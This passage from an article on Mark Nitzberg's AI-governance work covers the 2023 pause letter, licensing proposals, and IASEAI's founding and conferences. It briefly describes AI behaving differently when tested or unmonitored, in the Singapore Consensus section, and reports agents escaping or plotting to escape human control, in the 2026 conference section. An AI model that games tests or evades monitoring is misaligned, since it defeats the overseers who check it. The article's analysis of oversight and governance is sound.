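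The main reason the signatories gave was a race to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They feared propaganda, the loss of jobs and eventually the loss of control over civilisation, and did not want "unelected tech leaders" to make such decisions. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important at some point, and the signatories said that point had come. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months on shared safety protocols, while policymakers worked on new regulators, the tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) makes clear that research in general and products already on the market could continue.

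Nitzberg was among the early signatories of the pause letter. A copy of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on Google Groups lists him 32nd, as executive director of CHAI, and Russell second. e-Discovery Team's *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023) reproduces the same entry. Some names added to the list in its first days were forged, so the entry calls for a little caution, but nothing suggests that his was one of them.

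Nitzberg does not seem to have explained publicly why he signed the letter, and its text is a poor guide to what its signatories thought. For *Why They're Worried*, a 2023 paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails to early signatories and got 37 contributions. Nitzberg is not among the participants they name. Almost none of the contributors had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Contributors signed to give developers a reason to slow down, or to get the attention of regulators and the public. With so few replies the proportions mean little, but the motives varied enough that we can infer very little about Nitzberg's views from his signature alone. Nor is it evidence that he had changed his mind, since he had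 counted AGI risk among his professional concerns in 2020.

Critics responded at once, including researchers whose work the letter cites, as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported. The letter's first reference is a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental impact of language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on that paper objected that talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from harm that companies are already doing. Zysman and Nitzberg had made a similar argument in 2020. But many of the letter's demands, such as audits, liability and ways to identify synthetic content, would also help with present harms.

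Others doubted that companies would comply. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause. A company that stops alone falls behind its competitors. Benjamin Kuipers, one of the signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec, thought firms did not trust one another to stop. Peter Reiner, another signatory, replied that the letter at least gave cautious companies some cover. Falling back on a government moratorium was a reasonable answer in principle, but many legislatures would need more than six months just to pass the law.

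The threshold was a less noticed problem. The letter used the phrase "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the institute's answers to questions referred to "larger" systems. These differ because better training can make a smaller model more powerful than a larger one. Outsiders could not have checked either limit in advance, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size and nobody knows exactly how powerful a model will be until it has been trained. A verifiable pause would have required companies to disclose facts that they kept secret.

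No pause followed. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, which he saw as locked in a "race to the bottom". Governments took up some of the other ideas. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Companies can at least calculate beforehand whether a run will cross that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

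The institute went further in 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. FAR.AI's profile of Nitzberg lists one later joint document, the Singapore Consensus of June 2025, which sets out research priorities for AI safety.

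### *When Code Isn't Law*

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law" means that software can govern what people do as firmly as a statute. Zysman and Nitzberg endorsed the idea in 2020. *When Code Isn't Law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2024) starts from the fact that a trained system's behaviour emerges from training and is not written by anyone, so a regulator cannot directly specify it or audit it against rules.

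Suppose the law forbids a bank to use applicants' postcodes when it decides on loans. If programmers wrote the lending software by hand, an inspector can search the code for the postcode and see what each line does with it. A trained network consists of perhaps millions of numbers, and usually no single one stands for a postcode or a policy, so the inspector could read them all and still not know whether the bank was obeying the law. Deleting the postcode from the inputs doesn't solve this, because the network may infer the district from an applicant's school or shopping.

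The inspector can still test behaviour, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in clues to where the applicant lives. In 2020, Zysman and Nitzberg wrote that "reviewing each algorithm is not an effective approach to governance", but their objections about skilled staff, unexplainable results and trade secrets apply mostly to reading the code, and a behavioural test avoids most of them. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms from the outside, defends the practice in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) against academics who think rigorous audits need inside access.

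Like the drug-style trials, such tests can easily miss rare failures. If a system passes *n* independent tests that represent ordinary use, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less often than about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be one in a thousand, and ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million clean tests. Even that many would reveal little about misuse, because somebody trying to make the system misbehave does not pick requests at random.

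Judge and colleagues include formal verification among their proposals, which would mean proving mathematically that a system behaves as required on every permitted input. Such a proof needs an exact statement of the required behavior, and "the brakes engage within a tenth of a second" is far easier to state exactly than "never helps anyone build a weapon". AI systems have become very good at producing proofs that a computer can check, including the Unique Games proof, so proving things about software may soon take much less work, but deciding what to prove is still the alignment problem.

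Their other proposals are a consolidated authority, licences, compulsory disclosure about training data and modelling, and the ability to intervene quickly. They want to keep the expert agency, which has worked in aviation and nuclear power, and they want policymakers to contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into provably safe designs. The parts fit together reasonably well, because the agency can use the disclosures to decide what to test for and can withdraw a licence. Rapid intervention is for failures that the tests missed, but once a company has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, no agency can recall every copy.

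Licensing also looks more practical for general-purpose models than for the software Zysman and Nitzberg had in mind, which they expected to become as common as electrical wire. Only a few companies make the strongest models, and an agency could examine each one. The papers may also differ simply because Russell co-authored both of Nitzberg's proposals for official permission, the 2019 drug-style trials and the 2024 licences. The 2020 paper with Zysman was meant to raise questions and recommended no specific approach, so it is hard to tell how far Nitzberg's own view moved.

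In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes technology-specific rules of this kind. He argues that since the printing press, fear of new inventions has produced brittle laws that protect established firms and suppress experimentation. Licensing is more open to this objection than most regulation, because OpenAI can afford an application that would bankrupt a start-up. Lawmakers could spare small firms by requiring a licence only above some level of computing power or tested capability, but they would have to define the threshold that the pause letter left vague.

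## Founding IASEAI and its conferences, 2024–2026

In 2024 Nitzberg and Russell argued for licences in *When Code Isn't Law* and helped set up IASEAI to press governments for binding rules. It grew out of disappointment with official diplomacy. At the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. Cooperation then stalled, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian alliance that later joined IASEAI. A steering committee chaired by Russell began work in May 2024 on a "global civil-society voice" for safe and ethical AI, and IASEAI became a non-profit corporation that November.

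### Who runs it and who pays

Russell is IASEAI's president and public voice. Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists Nitzberg as interim executive director, secretary-treasurer and a board member, alongside Russell and Amir Banifatemi. In most non-profits, these roles would have him manage staff and operations, look after the records and accounts, and sit on the board that supervises management. Combining them is common in a new non-profit, but larger ones usually separate them.

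The Org dates his appointment to October 2024, a month before the incorporation. FAR.AI's biography also gives his title as interim and lists the post alongside his job at CHAI.

Much of IASEAI's money comes from the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The institute's grant notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), announced $1.85 million for general support five days before the first conference. A second notice, from July 2026, added $1.95 million. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, sits on IASEAI's steering committee and gave a keynote at its first conference. This doesn't prove that the institute steers IASEAI, but the association would be better placed to speak for a whole field if it relied less on one campaigning organisation.

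According to CDAC Network, IASEAI has more than 2,000 individual members. Organisations can join as affiliates, and CDAC Network and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI have done so. A Council develops policies and advises on the association's four areas of work: community, research, policy and education.

### Safety and ethics

The association's name covers both AI safety and AI ethics, whose research communities often work separately. AI safety, in the narrow sense, is about controlling very capable systems and preventing catastrophe, while AI ethics is about harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the main complaint on each side. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is hurting now. Safety researchers say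 that a demand for "justice" is too vague for an engineer to implement.

IASEAI's steering committee includes people from both sides. Tegmark and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio are among the best-known people warning of catastrophe. Kate Crawford studies how AI harms workers and the environment, and Alondra Nelson led the work on the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights. The committee also has two members from Tsinghua University in Beijing and others from Microsoft and IBM. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who sits on the Council, co-wrote the 2021 paper whose authors objected to the pause letter.

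Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart the safety and ethics communities are. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept the 6,442 that contained safety or ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant, and looked at who had co-written them. Among authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the communities, so most of the contact depends on a few people.

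The 83.1% seems to leave out collaborations with "mixed" authors. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2% of ethics researchers', were with their own side. That means about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between them, and 4.9 out of 5.9 is 83%. Mixed authors make up 51% of the group, but one keyword from the other side is enough to make an author mixed, so that share surely exaggerates how many people do both kinds of work. The split does look real, since random pairing would keep only about half of the counted collaborations within one camp, but it is between the two ends of a field with a large and poorly measured middle.

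### The 2025 conference

IASEAI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before the French government's AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February. The conference had more than 40 talks, and ICT4Peace lists tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and controlling real systems. Nitzberg is not among the ten keynote speakers ICT4Peace names. CDAC Network writes of "thousands of participants". Attendance was free but by invitation, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, so that figure presumably includes people watching online.

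Tegmark argued that people can get most of what they want from AI, such as better medicine, from "tool AI" that stays under human control. He argued that governments should prevent AGI because nobody knows how to control it. Knott's *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* records Tegmark's reply to people who call AGI inevitable, which was that drug companies don't tell the FDA that next year's release is inevitable. Groth, Nitzberg and Russell had used the same comparison for news feeds in 2019. The harder part of Tegmark's proposal is separating tools from agents, since the same model can answer a doctor's question or work unsupervised for a day.

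The economist Joseph Stiglitz thought the main problem was political. Companies' interests differ from society's, so a company can build a system that does what its owners want and still leaves everyone else worse off. He wanted regulation, taxes and intellectual property rules to narrow the gap, but SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) quotes him as saying "getting alignment is essentially impossible". His objection applies to CHAI's research too, since an assistance game doesn't determine whom the machine will assist.

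Evi Micha's talk addressed a technical version of that problem. Companies often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They then use the Bradley-Terry-Luce model to give each answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. Micha treated the scoring as an election and showed that the model breaks basic principles of voting theory, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*.

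Suppose, for example, that 51 of 100 people rank three answers A, B, C, the other 49 rank them B, C, A, and everyone compares every pair.

| Answer | Times preferred to A | Times preferred to B | Times preferred to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51 | 51 | 102 |
| B | 49 | – | 100 | 149 |
| C | 49 | 0 | – | 49 |

A majority prefers A to either alternative. But when every pair is compared equally often, the model orders answers by their total wins, so the chatbot learns to favour B. B may even be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 49 people rank A last. Engineers who use the standard method have picked a voting rule, probably without noticing. The talk suited IASEAI because its mathematics belongs to alignment research and ethics researchers have long asked whose preferences count.

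The two camps also favored similar policies. Drawing on her work in ethics, Mitchell told the conference that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, which is close to what Tegmark and Bengio wanted.

The conference's audience was less varied than its programme. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association For Safe And Ethical AI* complained that businesses that buy AI were "conspicuously absent", although they could demand safety from their suppliers. In the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), an attendee from the advocacy group observed that the conference had mainly drawn people already committed to AI safety.

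### The call to action

The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. The demands vary greatly in difficulty. Recognising the significance of recent advances in AI requires no money or legislation. More publicly funded research would need money from legislatures and work from universities. Binding safety standards need new laws, and global cooperation needs governments to accept limits that their rivals accept too. Another demand is to prevent social and institutional disruption caused by AI, which could involve employment, elections and the courts, and it would be hard to judge when a government had done enough to meet it.

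About sixty countries signed the summit's declaration a few days later. It favours open, inclusive and sustainable AI, praises the earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments companies made there. It sets no safety standards, and Knott points out that it does not mention the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain said the text was too vague about global governance and national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. IASEAI's call was much closer to Britain's objection. But diplomats usually settle such texts before leaders arrive, so a call issued three days earlier had little chance of changing the declaration.

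By late 2026 governments had done some of what IASEAI asked. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Britain started an international fund for alignment research with about £15 million, and the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI. It is hard to credit IASEAI with much of this. The EU had passed its law before the association existed, and California had been arguing about such rules since early 2024.

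There has been less progress on binding international limits. In September 2025, CHAI helped organise a campaign for an international agreement on "red lines", meaning things that no AI system may do or that nobody may use AI for. The campaign asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but they had not done so as of December 2026.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Nitzberg took part in the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), which was about priorities for AI safety research. SCAI's website lists him as one of many contributors from universities, companies and governments, including Chinese and American researchers. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had Bengio, Tegmark and Russell among its lead authors, so it is weak evidence of Nitzberg's own opinions.

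The document sorts research into three kinds. Development covers ways to specify what a system should do and build it to do so. Assessment covers ways to measure risks, including tests for dangerous abilities. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. The document calls this "defence in depth", because each stage may catch what the others miss.

Suppose each of the three stages misses one dangerous fault in ten. If the misses are independent, one fault in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets through all three, but if the stages share a blind spot, one in ten does. A shared blind spot is quite plausible, because a system that can recognise a test and behave well during it may also recognise when nobody is monitoring it. So research on whether the stages fail together could be more useful than further improving any one of them.

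The Consensus also argues that competitors can share some safety research without helping each other win, much as rival airlines benefit from investigating crashes together. This argument resembles Nitzberg and Zysman's 2022 case for compatible rules between countries that disagree about goals. Sharing works best for methods of measurement, because techniques that make a model more reliable also tend to make it more useful, so companies have a reason to keep them to themselves.

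### The 2026 conference

The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House in Paris, days after another government summit, in New Delhi, where Russell had spoken for IASEAI. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises his case for coordinated action, which is that harm from AI crosses borders. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the Paris conference and calls it the most important AI governance meeting of the year, which is generous because the conference could not commit any government to action.

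Russell asked the audience to imagine that the world had set up tests for AGI and that systems then began "failing all those tests and behaving dangerously". He meant that this was already happening. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) mentions AI agents that escaped human control or plotted to. A failed test has consequences only if somebody can delay a release because of it, and in most countries that decision still belongs to the company that built the system.

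Speakers called for international red lines and real-time monitoring, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference on Safe and Ethical AI*. Others proposed independent oversight and verification, so that companies would not be the only judges of their own systems. If companies choose and pay the verifiers, lenient ones will get more business, as lenient credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance* notes that the United States sent no meaningful delegation, a serious gap because American companies make most of the strongest models.

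AAAI Press, which is part of a long-established scientific society for AI, published the Proceedings of IASEAI Conference in July 2026. Conference papers count heavily toward jobs and promotion in computer science, so a refereed venue that welcomes both communities gives young researchers a practical reason to cross between them. The proceedings list 58 items alphabetically by first author, so the 25 papers from Li to Scher are a reasonable sample of the topics. Judging by their titles, only three are mainly about the most powerful systems. About nine are about present concerns such as privacy, bias, mental health and companies' environmental claims. Most of the others are about engineering or evaluation, including self-driving cars and a model that predicts foot complications in diabetic patients.

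IASEAI's research programme leans toward present harms and ordinary engineering, while the speeches that newspapers cover are mostly about losing control of AI. Both communities get to present their views, but someone who knew the association only from press reports would probably think it was a campaign against AGI.

One of the three papers on powerful systems, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes an international agreement to prevent the "premature creation" of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used in training and checks compliance by tracking AI chips. The proposal is far more precise than the pause letter, but it depends on the government that barely attended. The coalition would also need to tighten its limits regularly as better methods let developers do more with the same chips.

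IASEAI's Council has also taken on smaller problems. Helen McElhinney, who directs CDAC Network, chairs its working group on people's right to know when AI is shaping decisions about them. Putting such a right into law is much easier than agreeing on a treaty on superintelligence. The EU's AI Act already includes a version of it for many high-risk systems, although the postponement of the high-risk rules delays it too.
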